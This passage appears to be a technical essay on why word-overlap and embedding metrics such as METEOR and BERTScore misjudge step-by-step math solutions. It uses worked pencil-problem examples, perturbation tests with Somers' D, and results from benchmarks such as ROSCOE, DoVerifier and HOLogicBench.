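EmbedNum-1K tests sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, whereas BERTScore matches tokens. It also requires the model to work out that 20 is more than 15, which is harder than detecting that two numbers differ. The results therefore don't show how much a wrong number lowers BERTScore. They do suggest that switching to a newer embedding model would not be enough to fix the problem.

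### Signs, "not" and swapped roles

B adds instead of subtracting, but no word in B names the operation, so the mistake lowers the score only through the wrong result. In a solution written with symbols, writing a plus sign instead of a minus changes one token. A METEOR program that removes punctuation may drop both signs before matching, in which case the wrong sign doesn't affect the score.

Adding a "not" lowers a METEOR score less than getting a number wrong does. If a candidate copies all n words of the reference and inserts one more, recall is 1 and precision is n/(n + 1). Because METEOR puts most of the weight on recall, Fmean is 1 − 1/(10n + 1). For a 15-word reference, the score after the chunk penalty is 0.992. Leaving out a "not" from the reference lowers recall instead and gives 0.938. The omission lowers the score about eight times as much as the insertion, although both reverse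 the meaning of the sentence.

Swapping two numbers adds no new words. This version of the pencil solution swaps 18 and 42: "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils. Giving away 42 pencils leaves 18 pencils." The question says 18 pencils are given away, so both the step and the final answer are wrong. All 15 words still have a match, in five chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (5/15)³ = 0.019 and METEOR gives 0.981. B scores lower, although it has only one wrong number.

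BERTScore could in principle do better on negation, since a "not" changes the vectors of the words around it, but the size of the change depends on what the language model has learned. Allyson Ettinger tested how BERT handles negation in *What BERT is not* (2019) by having it complete sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one for every affirmative sentence, but for none of the negated ones.

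The vectors do contain some of this information. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025), a classifier detected negation from BERT embeddings with an accuracy of 0.99. Eleven dimensions, out of the 768 in a standard BERT vector, were enough to reach 95 percent of that accuracy. Cosine similarity uses all the dimensions, so a large change in a few of them may hardly affect it. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) shows this effect in some sentence embeddings, where a negated sentence lies closer to the original than one with a slight, harmless change.

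Studies of metrics agree that negation lowers the score but disagree about whether the drop is large enough. BERTScore passed the negation test of He and colleagues, who required only that the average score fall as they negated more sentences. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) looked at translations that distort the sentiment of a text. For all three metrics, the average scores for one critical error and one non-critical error differed by at most three points. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, cite an earlier experiment that damaged sentences step by step. Scores fell for the other kinds of damage but stayed fairly high for negation.

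Anschütz and colleagues then tried to fix this by training a version of BLEURT, a metric that learns from human ratings of translations, on 68,780 sentence pairs they had collected, half negations and half paraphrases. On the *DEMETR* measure, the new metric, NegBLEURT, had a sensitivity to negation of 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20. Its sensitivity to wrong numbers was only 0.09, compared with 0.05. Training on negations therefore did little to help the metric detect wrong numbers, and a metric for mathematics would need examples of every kind of error it is supposed to catch.

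BERTScore can also fail to penalize a text that is missing its end. When He and colleagues cut words from the end of news summaries, precision rose enough to offset the fall in recall, so F1 did not drop as it should. They recommend reporting precision and recall as well as F1, or giving recall more weight.

### Whether idf weighting helps

Since the loss from a wrong number is so diluted, an obvious remedy is to give numbers more weight. BERTScore's idf option does this for rare ones. If a number has k times the average weight of the reference's tokens, its effect on recall becomes

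k(1 − c)/n

With k = 3, n = 30 and c = 0.9, the loss grows from 0.003 to 0.010, a limited improvement. Even if the wrong number carried all the weight, recall would fall only to c, so a close match would still score 0.9.

Many numbers are also common, so idf gives them little weight. If 60 of 100 reference solutions contain a 2, its weight is 0.51, compared with 3.91 for a number that occurs in two of them. When a number is split into pieces, the pieces may be common even if the number is rare. Idf helps more when the wrong number occurs in none of the references, because that number then has a very high weight in the candidate's precision.

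Idf often makes BERTScore even less sensitive to errors in the words that carry the logic. Most solutions contain an equals sign, and many contain "so" or "not", so idf pushes the weights of these tokens towards zero. On Zhang and colleagues' sentence pairs with swapped words, idf raised BERTScore's result only from 0.685 to 0.693.

### Validity depends on the premises

A program that extracted the values from B and the reference could catch many wrong numbers, such as 78 where the reference has 42. But catching a wrong inference requires checking the step against its premises (the problem and the candidate's own earlier steps), and neither metric compares it with them.

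The second sentences of the pencil solutions show the difference. Each has the form "Giving away 18 pencils leaves ___ pencils," and the table gives its METEOR score against the reference's second sentence.

| Solution | Pencils before | Pencils after | Does the step follow? | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60 | 42 | Yes | 0.999 |
| A | 50 | 32 | Yes | 0.841 |
| B | 60 | 78 | No | 0.841 |
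| D | 50 | 42 | No | 0.999 |

D's second sentence is identical to the reference's, so any metric that compares only these two sentences must give it full marks. A and B get the same score, although only A's step follows from what came before it. Better synonym matching or embeddings can't solve this, because the sentence doesn't include the number of pencils before the subtraction.

When BERTScore is run on the whole solution, the 50 in D's first sentence affects the vectors in its second, which may lower the score slightly. The score falls because D's context differs from the reference's, so the same 50 would also lower the score of A's step, even though that step is valid.

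Chen and Eger argue that evaluation should use natural language inference instead of similarity. An inference model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Swapping the two texts can change the result, unlike with BERTScore's F1. For translation, Chen and Eger ran the model in both directions between candidate and reference and averaged the results. In their tests, these metrics chose a correct paraphrase over a text with a content error about 92 percent of the time.

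On ordinary translations, however, the inference metrics correlated less with human ratings than BERTScore did (about 0.45 against 0.62). Mixing a small share of the inference score into an existing metric generally improved both kinds of result. Chen and Eger compare the candidate with the reference, but checking D's second step in a worked solution requires the problem and D's first sentence as the premise.

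Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU barely penalizes a swap of cause and effect, such as "A because B" for "B because A", and argue that BERTScore's contextual embeddings capture word order and connections between distant words. The evidence on order partly supports them. BERTScore beat METEOR on the sentence pairs with swapped words and passed a test by He and colleagues that put sentences in the wrong order. A BERT classifier trained on swapped-word pairs did better still on them, at 0.831, so BERT can learn more about order than BERTScore uses. Zhang and colleagues report no separate test of cause and effect.

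A metric that was perfectly sensitive to word order could still misjudge an inference. Suppose a problem states that the street gets wet whenever it rains, and that it rained. The reference solution reads "It rained, so the street is wet." One candidate reads "The street is wet because it rained," which is correct. Another reads "The street is wet, so it rained," which is a fallacy, since a burst pipe could also have wet the street. Both candidates reverse the order of the reference's clauses. METEOR gives 0.841 to the correct one and 0.961 to the fallacy, because the fallacy uses the same words as the reference.

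## Why a correct solution by another route scores low

A wrong number lowers a solution's score only slightly, but reaching the right answer by a different method can remove most of the score. Candidate C, which is correct but counts in boxes, has a METEOR score of only 0.248. Correct solutions also differ in other ways, some of which lower METEOR and BERTScore scores much less.

### Six kinds of difference

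Two correct solutions can differ in method, step size, the order of independent steps, notation, units and wording. Each solution in this table is correct and differs from the pencil reference mainly in one of these respects. The scores count only exact matches, except in the first row, where the synonym pass also matches "contain" to "hold".

| Difference | Solution | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "5 boxes of 12 pencils contain 60 pencils. Giving away 18 pencils leaves 42 pencils." | 1.000 |
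| Units | "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 5 dozen pencils. Giving away 1.5 dozen pencils leaves 3.5 dozen pencils." | 0.770 |
| Step size | "Giving away 18 of the 5 × 12 pencils leaves 42 pencils." | 0.638 |
| Method (C) | "18 pencils fill 1.5 boxes, so 3.5 boxes are left. 3.5 × 12 = 42." | 0.248 |
| Notation | "5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 18 = 42." | 0.172 |

Candidate B, which ends with 78 pencils, scores 0.932, higher than all of these except the synonym version. Without the synonym pass, that version only ties with B. The version in symbols scores lowest, even though it follows the same route as the reference and uses the same numbers. It contains none of the reference's words, and each of its five matching numbers forms a separate chunk, so the penalty reaches its maximum.

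The steps in the pencil problem can't be swapped, because the second needs the 60 from the first. To see the effect of order, suppose a reference contains two independent steps: "Mia has 42 pencils. Leo has 30 pencils." A candidate that swaps the two sentences is equally correct but gets a METEOR score of 0.5. METEOR minimizes crossing links, so it matches the first "has" to the first "has" and the first "pencils" to the first "pencils", although they now belong to different people. Each of the eight links then becomes a separate chunk. A candidate that keeps the original order but wrongly gives Leo 31 pencils scores 0.865.

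When two sentences share no words, as in "Mia kept 42 pencils. Leo owns 30 crayons," swapping them leaves two chunks and a METEOR score of 0.992. METEOR therefore penalizes reordering only slightly in varied prose, but much more in the repetitive sentences of a worked solution. BERTScore, which has no chunk penalty, is less affected by reordering, and it also allows for synonyms.

A grader could remove the differences in wording and notation by rewriting both solutions as equations. The reference becomes 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 18 = 42. C becomes 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5, 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and 3.5 × 12 = 42. The two still share only the final result, 42, because a different method produces different intermediate values. BERTScore may give C's other numbers partial credit, but B should still score higher because nearly all of its tokens have an exact match in the reference.

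Harder problems leave more room for such differences. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems with diagrams. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating around a point, and it has two reference solutions. The first calculates each mass's contribution from its position and the angular velocity, then adds them. The second builds the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how the mass is distributed, and multiplies it by the angular velocity. GPT-5.4 took the first route and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second, and both got the right answer.

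### Counting the routes

If a problem needs four independent results, such as the costs of four items on a bill, a solution can calculate them in 4! = 24 orders. With two methods for each result, there are also 2⁴ = 16 combinations of methods, giving 24 × 16 = 384 routes before counting differences in wording or step size.

Dependencies reduce the number of orders. If the second result needs the first and the fourth needs the third, only 6 of the 24 orders remain. But the number of combinations of methods still doubles with each result that has two possible methods, so ten such results give 1,024 combinations.

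*HOLogicBench* uses an algorithm to list every minimal derivation for its 1,379 problems, which require choosing, combining or ranking rules in law and finance. A minimal derivation justifies the answer without unnecessary steps. The average problem has 192 of them, but the average varies by kind of reasoning, from about 5 where one rule takes priority over another to 788 where one rule modifies another.

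### Several references and the best score

METEOR allows for differences between good translations by scoring the candidate against each available reference separately and keeping the highest score. If the pencil problem had a second reference solution that counts in boxes, C could score close to 1.

Even in translation, a few references cover only a small part of the possible wordings. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built a tool that lets annotators record huge numbers of correct translations compactly, and found that ordinary sentences have billions of them. Four references can still be useful because correct translations of the same sentence tend to share many words, but solutions that use different methods often don't.

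Ignoring order, the four-item bill can be solved with 16 combinations of methods. A solution picked at random from these uses the same method as a single reference for two of the four results on average. Adding a second reference that uses the other method for every result raises the average for the better match to 2.75. Only 2 of the 16 combinations then match a reference completely, and covering them all would take 16 references. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because people and models don't pick methods at random, so two or three references may cover most of the solutions they actually write.

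But good alternative references are hard to get. For the 283 problems in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, experts looked for substantially different solutions, using strategies suggested by a language model, and kept the ones they had verified. They found a second solution for 72 problems and a third solution for 14. When a problem had more than one reference, the same model output could score very differently depending on which was used. In *SOCREVAL*, He, Zhang and Roth (2023) had already argued for evaluating reasoning without references, in part because scores depend on who wrote the references and how many there are.

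More references don't help if they all share the same requirement. Every solution in that benchmark mixes text with drawn steps, and a model that writes only text gets zero for the drawings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the joint highest accuracy on questions with a text answer, at 38.3 percent, but its overall reasoning score was 38.1. Janus-Pro, which can draw, answered 0.4 percent of the questions correctly and scored 41.0. The benchmark counts the inability to draw as a weakness, which is fair if drawing is part of the task, but this ranking is badly wrong as a measure of whether the reasoning is correct.

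Keeping the best score also has a drawback, because an extra reference can raise a wrong solution's score but never lower it. Suppose the new pencil reference is identical to C. A copy of C that ends with 32 instead of 42 then scores 0.933. Against the original reference alone, it would have scored even lower than C.

*HOLogicBench* compares each model's reasoning with all the minimal derivations and keeps the best BERTScore. This full set of references removes the penalty for taking another valid route, but it doesn't make the metric any better at detecting errors. Across 16 model configurations, the average BERTScore ranged only from 0.733 to 0.748, while accuracy ranged from 45 to 66 percent. On a sample of 500 problems, another language model checked how many of the critical steps each model had carried out correctly. MiniMax-M3 got 27 percent right and Gemini 3.1 Flash 18 percent, although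 their answer accuracy was almost the same and the BERTScores of all five models tested were within about half a point of each other on a 100-point scale.

### Deriving one expression from another

In some formal subjects, a program can test whether the candidate's result is equivalent to the reference, however different the two look. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* does this for causal questions with a program called DoVerifier.

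The expressions it compares are probabilities. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where someone observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to bring X about. If a coin toss decides who takes a medicine, the two are equal, so patients who took it recover as often as patients would if a doctor made them take it. If sicker patients are more likely to choose the medicine, the two probabilities can differ. Judea Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting such expressions using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The rules permit adding or dropping an observation, exchanging an intervention for an observation, and adding or dropping an intervention. Each rule applies only when the graph implies a particular independence between the variables.

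DoVerifier searches for a chain of such rewrites between the model's expression and the reference:

1. It converts both expressions to a standard form, so that the order of the conditions no longer matters.
2. It applies every permitted rule of do-calculus and probability to the model's expression, and collects the results.
3. It does the same to each new expression, skipping any it has already seen.
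4. It accepts the answer if it reaches the reference, and gives up at a set number of steps.

Every permitted rewrite preserves the expression's value, so a chain of rewrites that reaches the reference proves that the two are equal under that graph. Failing to find a chain within the step limit doesn't prove that they are unequal, because a longer chain might exist.

DoVerifier made no mistakes on more than 10,000 artificial pairs that were one to four rewrites apart. The same rules had generated the pairs, so this mainly tests the software. The more informative test used answers from four small open models to CLadder, a set of causal questions with a formal expression as the reference. The last column shows the share of string comparison's rejections that DoVerifier recovered, calculated from the rounded acceptance rates.

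| Model | Accepted by string comparison | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by DoVerifier | Rejected answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 17% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 80% | 58% | 84% | 20% |

Mistral-7B scores almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B under string comparison, but 21 points higher under DoVerifier. BLEU reverses the order, with 0.33 for Mistral and 0.36 for Llama. GPT-4o, given the reference and the causal graph, accepted fewer answers than string comparison did for two of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it must have rejected exact matches to the reference that made up at least 22 percent of all answers.

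The same work gives two wrong expressions with a high BERTScore. The reference for both is P(Y | X). One model wrote P(Y | V1), which conditions on the wrong variable, and another wrote P(Y), which leaves out the condition. Both scored 0.91. Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale, so 0.91 indicates less similarity than it seems to. But a cutoff of 0.9 would still accept both, even though the altered or missing symbol is the essential part of such a short expression.

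If DoVerifier's derivation check uses the causal graph from the model's own answer, a wrong graph may allow a wrong expression to pass. The check also needs expressions in a formal notation, which CLadder makes easy with its fixed format and small number of variables. The search grows quickly with larger graphs. DoVerifier compares only the expressions, so it wouldn't detect faulty reasoning that led to the right one.

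The work sets out four requirements for a good evaluator, and they apply well beyond causal questions. First, rewriting a step in an equivalent form should not change the score. Second, reordering independent steps should not change it either. Third, an invalid step should lower the score. Fourth, two valid derivations of the same result should get similar scores. In the pencil and crayon examples, METEOR fails the first, second and fourth requirements and meets the third only weakly.

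### Solutions as graphs

There is no complete set of rules for rewriting the English prose of ordinary word problems, but a solution can still be reduced to its results and the connections between them. These are usually represented as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points and arrows with no loops. Each point is a result, with an arrow to every result that depends on it. In the pencil reference, 5 and 12 lead to 60, and 60 and 18 lead to 42. Any order that puts each result after the ones it depends on fits the same graph, so all 24 orders of the four-item bill share one graph.

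*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) uses such graphs without a reference solution, building them by asking a model to state which earlier steps each step uses. A solution counts as "perfect reasoning" if its final answer is right and every other result in it leads to a later one. The test needs only the reference answer, so C passes. But it doesn't check whether a result follows from the ones before it, so D also passes despite its two arithmetic errors.

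The test can also fail a correct solution. If the pencil reference ended by checking that 42 + 18 = 60 before giving the answer, no later step would use the check, so the solution would no longer count as perfect. A solution that mixes two valid methods can fail in the same way. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended thinking gave the right answer in 52.4 percent of attempts but reached perfect reasoning in only 17.0 percent. Some of the gap may come from guesswork, which the test was meant to expose, and some from harmless extra steps.

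In *Beyond Input Understanding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare solutions with references to find out why models reason worse in languages such as Swahili and Telugu. They needed a comparison that didn't depend on language. For each problem, one model writes five reference derivations in English. A second model turns each derivation into a graph whose points, called anchors, are equations, quantities and other checkable results. It then looks for every anchor in the solution under test and records whether the solution establishes it, attempts it, gets it wrong or omits it. The comparison uses the best-matching graph of the five.

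Three measures come out of this:

- Anchor recall is the share of anchors that the solution establishes.
- Path fidelity is the share of arrows whose two ends the solution establishes in a permissible order.
- The harmful action rate is the share of relevant mathematical moves that are wrong or go in circles.

Suppose a pencil graph has just two anchors, 60 and 42. C is correct but never calculates 60, so its anchor recall is 1/2. Its path fidelity is 0 because the only arrow between the anchors is missing 60 at one end. B establishes 60 but gets the second anchor wrong, and it receives the same two scores. Only the harmful action rate distinguishes the two solutions. The second model's instructions are to leave unmatched anchors empty instead of forcing a match. This keeps the record accurate, but C still loses the points. Any check for particular intermediate values has the same problem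 when a correct derivation skips them.

Among solutions with a correct final answer, anchor recall was 0.96 on easy problems and 0.79 on hard ones, so correct solutions to the hard problems were missing about a fifth of the anchors. Different routes, skipped steps and mistakes by the second model could all contribute. The second model's mistakes are probably not the main cause, since the automatic recall figures correlated at 0.96 with those from human annotators.

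Five references also add less variety than one might expect. When Zhang, Li and colleagues compared each derivation with the other four for the same problem, recall against the closest match averaged 0.98 overall and 0.95 on hard problems. They take this as evidence that the graphs share a sound mathematical core. It may also mean that one model tends to solve a problem the same way each time, in which case the references cover little more than one route.

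A grader can also stop using the reference when the candidate takes a different route. *StatEval* (2025), a benchmark for statistics, has a language model sort each proof into "aligned" or "divergent" by comparing its strategy with the reference. The grader uses the reference's steps as a checklist only for aligned proofs. For a divergent proof, it checks whether the assumptions and the conditions of the theorems hold, and then whether the argument is coherent. Under this scheme C would be graded fairly, provided that the first model sorts it correctly. Alternatively, a model can correct the candidate, and the corrected version, which follows the candidate's own route, can serve as the reference.

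### When the route is part of the task

Sometimes a departure from the reference is a mistake. An exercise may tell students to solve an equation by completing the square, and a student who uses the quadratic formula hasn't done the exercise, even if the answer is right. A clinical protocol may require a kidney test before anyone calculates a dose, and skipping the test is an error even if the dose is correct. And if Mia's teacher asks how many pencils she bought as well as how many are left, C answers only half the question.

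Some tasks prescribe the rules a solution may use. This is the best argument for comparing solutions with a reference, but it gives little support to METEOR or BERTScore, because prescribed rules rarely allow only one route. The problems in *HOLogicBench* that draw on law allow only the rules supplied with the question, and models must cite one at each step. Departing from those rules is an error, and in a sample of 80 correct answers from the whole benchmark, a language model found faulty reasoning behind 12. Yet the benchmark's problems have an average of 192 minimal derivations each.

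Even when only one route is acceptable, word overlap is a poor test of whether a solution took it. "5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 18 = 42." follows the prescribed route exactly and gets 0.172, while B departs from it at the subtraction and gets 0.932. If certain steps are compulsory, a grader can list them and check for each directly.

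## Testing a metric on solutions whose errors are known

The pencil examples show how METEOR treats one problem. To find out how often a metric goes wrong on other problems, a grader can run a perturbation test, which means inserting known errors into correct solutions and checking whether the scores fall. The test takes little manual work because a program can insert most of the errors, and it gives a separate result for each kind of error. It needs careful design, though, because a metric can get a perfect result on a badly designed test and still be useless for grading.

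### Building the test

1. Collect correct solutions to the kind of problem that the metric will have to grade, and use them as references.
2. Copy each reference and plant one error in the copy, such as a wrong number, a wrong operation, a negated statement or a missing step.
3. Add correct solutions that differ from the reference, including rewordings, versions with longer or shorter steps, and solutions by other methods.
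4. Score all the candidates against their references.
5. For each kind of error, calculate how often the correct solutions score higher than the ones with that error.

Without the third step, the only correct candidates are copies of the references, so a metric can pass by detecting any difference from the reference. That isn't enough in real grading, where nearly every correct solution also differs from the reference.

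The planted errors need checking as well. Swapping two steps creates no error if neither depends on the other. A program that replaces one number usually leaves the rest of the solution unchanged, so changing 60 to 50 in the pencil reference produces candidate D, where the answer is still 42. Models often carry a mistake into later steps, as in candidate A, so a good test includes both kinds of error. The correct variants should also resemble what models write. If models almost always use the reference's method, a test full of unusual methods will make the metric look worse than it is.

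### Somers' D by hand

Somers' D is a rank correlation that measures how well a score separates solutions with an error from those without. The calculation pairs every error-free solution with every solution that contains the error. A pair is concordant if the error-free solution scores higher and discordant if it scores lower. A tied pair is neither, but it still counts towards the total number of pairs.

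Somers' D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A Somers' D of 1 means every error-free solution outscores every solution with the error. At 0, the metric does no better than chance, and a negative value means the solutions with the error usually score higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the metric puts in the right order. If each tie counts as half a success, it equals (1 + Somers' D) / 2, so a Somers' D of 0.5 corresponds to 75 percent.

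Golovneva and colleagues write the same quantity as τ(X, Y) / τ(X, X), where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, X records whether a solution has the error and Y is its score. They divide by τ(X, X) to correct for the many ties that arise because X has only two values. Without this correction, the ties would keep τ below 1 even for a perfect metric.

In the comparison of routes, the five correct variants of the pencil solution had METEOR scores of 1.000 (a synonym), 0.770 (dozens), 0.638 (one merged step), 0.248 (candidate C) and 0.172 (symbols only). Candidate B, which adds instead of subtracting, scored 0.932. Only the synonym variant scored higher, which gives one concordant pair and four discordant ones, so Somers' D is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6. The table shows the same calculation for other errors.

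| Planted error | METEOR | Somers' D against a copy of the reference | Somers' D against the five variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, answer unchanged (candidate D) | 0.932 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Wrong number, carried forward (candidate A) | 0.861 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Wrong operation (candidate B) | 0.932 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 18 and 42 swapped | 0.981 | 1 | −0.6 |
| First step missing | 0.492 | 1 | 0.2 |

METEOR detects all five errors perfectly when the correct solution is a copy of the reference, but it does worse than chance on four of them when the correct solutions vary. I chose the variants to be as different as possible, so −0.6 is not an estimate for real data.

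METEOR detects the missing step better than the other errors because deleting the first sentence removes 8 of the 15 words it could match.

### The ROSCOE experiments

Golovneva and colleagues introduced this kind of test for step-by-step reasoning, along with ROSCOE, a suite of 18 scores. They took reference solutions from six datasets and changed half of the solutions with 12 rules, which include repeating, deleting, reordering or negating a step and inserting a step from another solution. Four of the rules apply only to mathematics. They replace one number, replace one operation, shuffle all the numbers, or shuffle all the operations. Three of the datasets are mathematical (MATH, the algebra problems of AQUA, and ASDIV, where each solution is a single equation). The other three contain deductions and explanations in words.

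They also collected 965 model-written solutions from five more datasets, including GSM8K, and had five experts mark the errors in each step. The experts needed about two and a half minutes per solution. Crowd workers had proved too inaccurate, even at more than $30 an hour.

Many of the ROSCOE scores rest on a step alignment. An encoder turns each step of the candidate and each sentence of a comparison text into a vector. The alignment of step hᵢ with sentences s₁, s₂ and so on is then

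alignment(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

If the best cosines of two steps are 0.9 and 0.6, their alignments are 0.95 and 0.80. Some ROSCOE scores average these values, giving 0.875. Others take the lowest, 0.80, so good steps dilute a bad one less than they do in METEOR and BERTScore. But taking the lowest value doesn't check a step against its premises, so the second sentence of candidate D still gets an alignment of 1 with the reference.

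Other ROSCOE scores compare whole texts, use an inference model to detect contradictions, or measure fluency. Solutions can be compared with the reference, but the main results compare them with the problem statement, for both ROSCOE and the older metrics. In that setting, BERTScore reached a Somers' D of 0.124 on MATH and 0.322 on ASDIV. These figures are weak evidence of how BERTScore performs with a reference, because a correct solution need not resemble the question.

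They are also the best results across all kinds of error in each dataset. The 0.124 is for a repeated step, which makes a solution clumsy but not wrong. The table lists some kinds of error separately for MATH. Its last two columns show a ROSCOE score that compares the whole solution with the whole problem. The first column uses an encoder that Golovneva and colleagues trained for this purpose, and the second uses an ordinary one.

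| Planted error in MATH | BERTScore, with the problem | BERTScore, with the reference | ROSCOE, trained encoder | ROSCOE, ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | 0.124 | 0.972 | 0.679 | 0.059 |
| Deleted step | 0.089 | 0.978 | 0.216 | 0.172 |
| Negated step | 0.010 | 0.964 | 0.777 | 0.063 |
| Replaced number | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.192 |
| Replaced operation | 0.016 | 0.999 | 0.757 | 0.089 |

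BERTScore looks almost perfect when it compares solutions with the reference, and its best result is 1.000 on all six datasets. Golovneva and colleagues explain the perfect scores by pointing out that the error-free candidates in this test are the references themselves. The pencil table has the same flaw, because METEOR also got 1 there against a copy of the reference.

Even this easy test can show that a metric completely misses one kind of error. ROUGE, which counts shared word sequences, scored 1.000 for a replaced number in ASDIV and exactly 0 for a replaced operation. The program probably drops symbols such as + and − before it counts, which makes the correct and altered texts identical. Golovneva and colleagues suggest instead that counting word sequences misses small changes within a step, but that doesn't explain why ROUGE detected a single changed number.

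The strong results in the fourth column come partly from the encoder having seen the same kinds of error in training. Golovneva and colleagues trained it to place a problem's vector close to that of the correct solution and far from that of a version with a planted error. They used separate problems for training and testing, but the same rules for planting errors. On ASDIV, the best result among the alignment scores was 0.879 with this encoder, 0.515 with the model they started from and 0.198 with another ordinary encoder.

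That advantage did not hold for the errors that experts had marked in GSM8K solutions. The best of ROSCOE's similarity scores reached 0.514 with the trained encoder and 0.638 with the model before training. BERTScore's best was 0.235, again in comparison with the problem, but this was for missing steps, while the 0.514 was for redundant ones. For missing steps, the similarity scores with the trained encoder reached only 0.222, no better than BERTScore.

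Some kinds of error were also too rare to support any conclusion. BERTScore got 0.955 for repetition in GSM8K, but only two of the 200 solutions contained a repeated step.

### High averages and borrowed cut-offs

Benchmarks often report a model's average BERTScore without testing whether the metric scores solutions with known errors lower than correct ones. If it doesn't, a high average can't show that the model's solutions are right.

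In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, papers that pool the results of earlier studies. The models received the abstracts of those studies, either as published or with the factual claims reversed. The researchers used BERTScore to compare each conclusion with the one in the original meta-analysis. Across seven model configurations, average scores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the published abstracts and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the reversed ones. Five of the seven scored slightly higher with the reversed claims, although the differences were smaller than the statistical error.

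Three language models graded the same conclusions, averaging 2.55 to 3.16 out of 5 for those written from the true abstracts and 0.98 to 1.19 for those written from the reversed ones. Ha and colleagues had compared these judges with annotators who had medical backgrounds, on conclusions written from true abstracts or from no abstracts, and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.81. Given the judges' scores, it is hard to argue that the two sets of conclusions were equally good. A more sensitive test would count how often the conclusion from true evidence scored higher than the one from reversed evidence for the same meta-analysis, since averages can hide a small but consistent difference.

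Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, found a similar compression in mathematics. They gave four models 95 open questions from Greek university entrance examinations and scored the answers with BERTScore and with a language model. The language model had a marking scheme as well as a reference solution published by a federation of private tutors. Both scores are percentages.

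| Model | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 | 19.5 |
| KriKri-8B | 72.5 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 71.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 93.4 |

BERTScore ranked the best and worst models correctly, but only four points apart, and it ranked KriKri above Gemma. Over all ten examination subjects, it ranked Qwen last, at 63.9, below Llama at 65.7, while the judge gave Qwen 75.5 and Llama 30.8. The judge sometimes gave a quarter of the credit for a wrong answer, but that much leniency can't account for a gap of 74 points in mathematics.

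One of their examples, from a school entrance examination, shows how a wrong answer can score well. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. After Orpheus gives Hypatia some of his, she has twice as many as before and he has three more than she does. The question asks how many each had at first, and the answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia. Llama answered 15 and 12, the numbers they have after the exchange, and BERTScore gave it 0.71. The reference solution also calculates 15 and 12 as intermediate steps, so both wrong numbers appear in it.

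A cut-off score for accepting solutions may work on one dataset and fail on another, even if Somers' D is 1 on both. Suppose that correct solutions score 0.99 and wrong ones 0.97 in the first dataset, and 0.95 and 0.90 in the second. The metric separates correct from wrong solutions perfectly within each dataset, but any cut-off low enough to accept the correct solutions in the second also accepts the wrong ones in the first.

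Differences in length alone can make a cut-off that works on one set of solutions fail on another. One wrong number lowers METEOR to about 0.932 in a 15-word solution and to 0.990 in a 100-word one, so a cut-off of 0.95 catches only the error in the shorter solution. Golovneva and colleagues found the same problem with their own scores and with older metrics. For one ROSCOE score, a cut-off of about 0.95 picked out solutions with a repeated step in EntailmentBank, a set of science deductions. On EQASC, a set of short explanations, the same cut-off would have rejected almost every solution, including those without errors. Anyone who needs a cut-off therefore has to set it on labeled solutions from the same source as the ones they will grade.

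### Degrees of correctness

Planted errors divide solutions into right and wrong, but an answer can also be incomplete, or correct with something false added. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers to school and university questions into eight classes. Exact copies, rewordings and other correct answers share the top rank. The lower ranks are, in order, correct answers with true additions, partial answers, correct answers with false additions, other wrong answers and contradictions. A language model wrote and labeled the answers. People relabeled about a fifth of them and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78).

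Yotkova and colleagues used 7,827 test answers to measure how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer from the better class. METEOR did so 53.7 percent of the time and BERTScore 56.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The table shows some of the harder comparisons and includes a new metric, CAP (Context-Aware Precision).

| Better answer | Worse answer | METEOR | BERTScore | CAP |
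|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Partial | 41.3% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Another correct answer | Wrong | 39.9% | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Correct with true additions | Correct with false additions | 36.4% | 30.9% | 69.5% |
| Correct with true additions | Partial | 70.7% | 32.0% | 16.3% |

The second row is closest to the problem of different solution routes, and METEOR does worse than chance on it. METEOR's one good result, in the last row, follows from its formula, which penalizes omissions far more than padding. The order of the classes in that row is also debatable, and Yotkova and colleagues allow changing it to suit the application.

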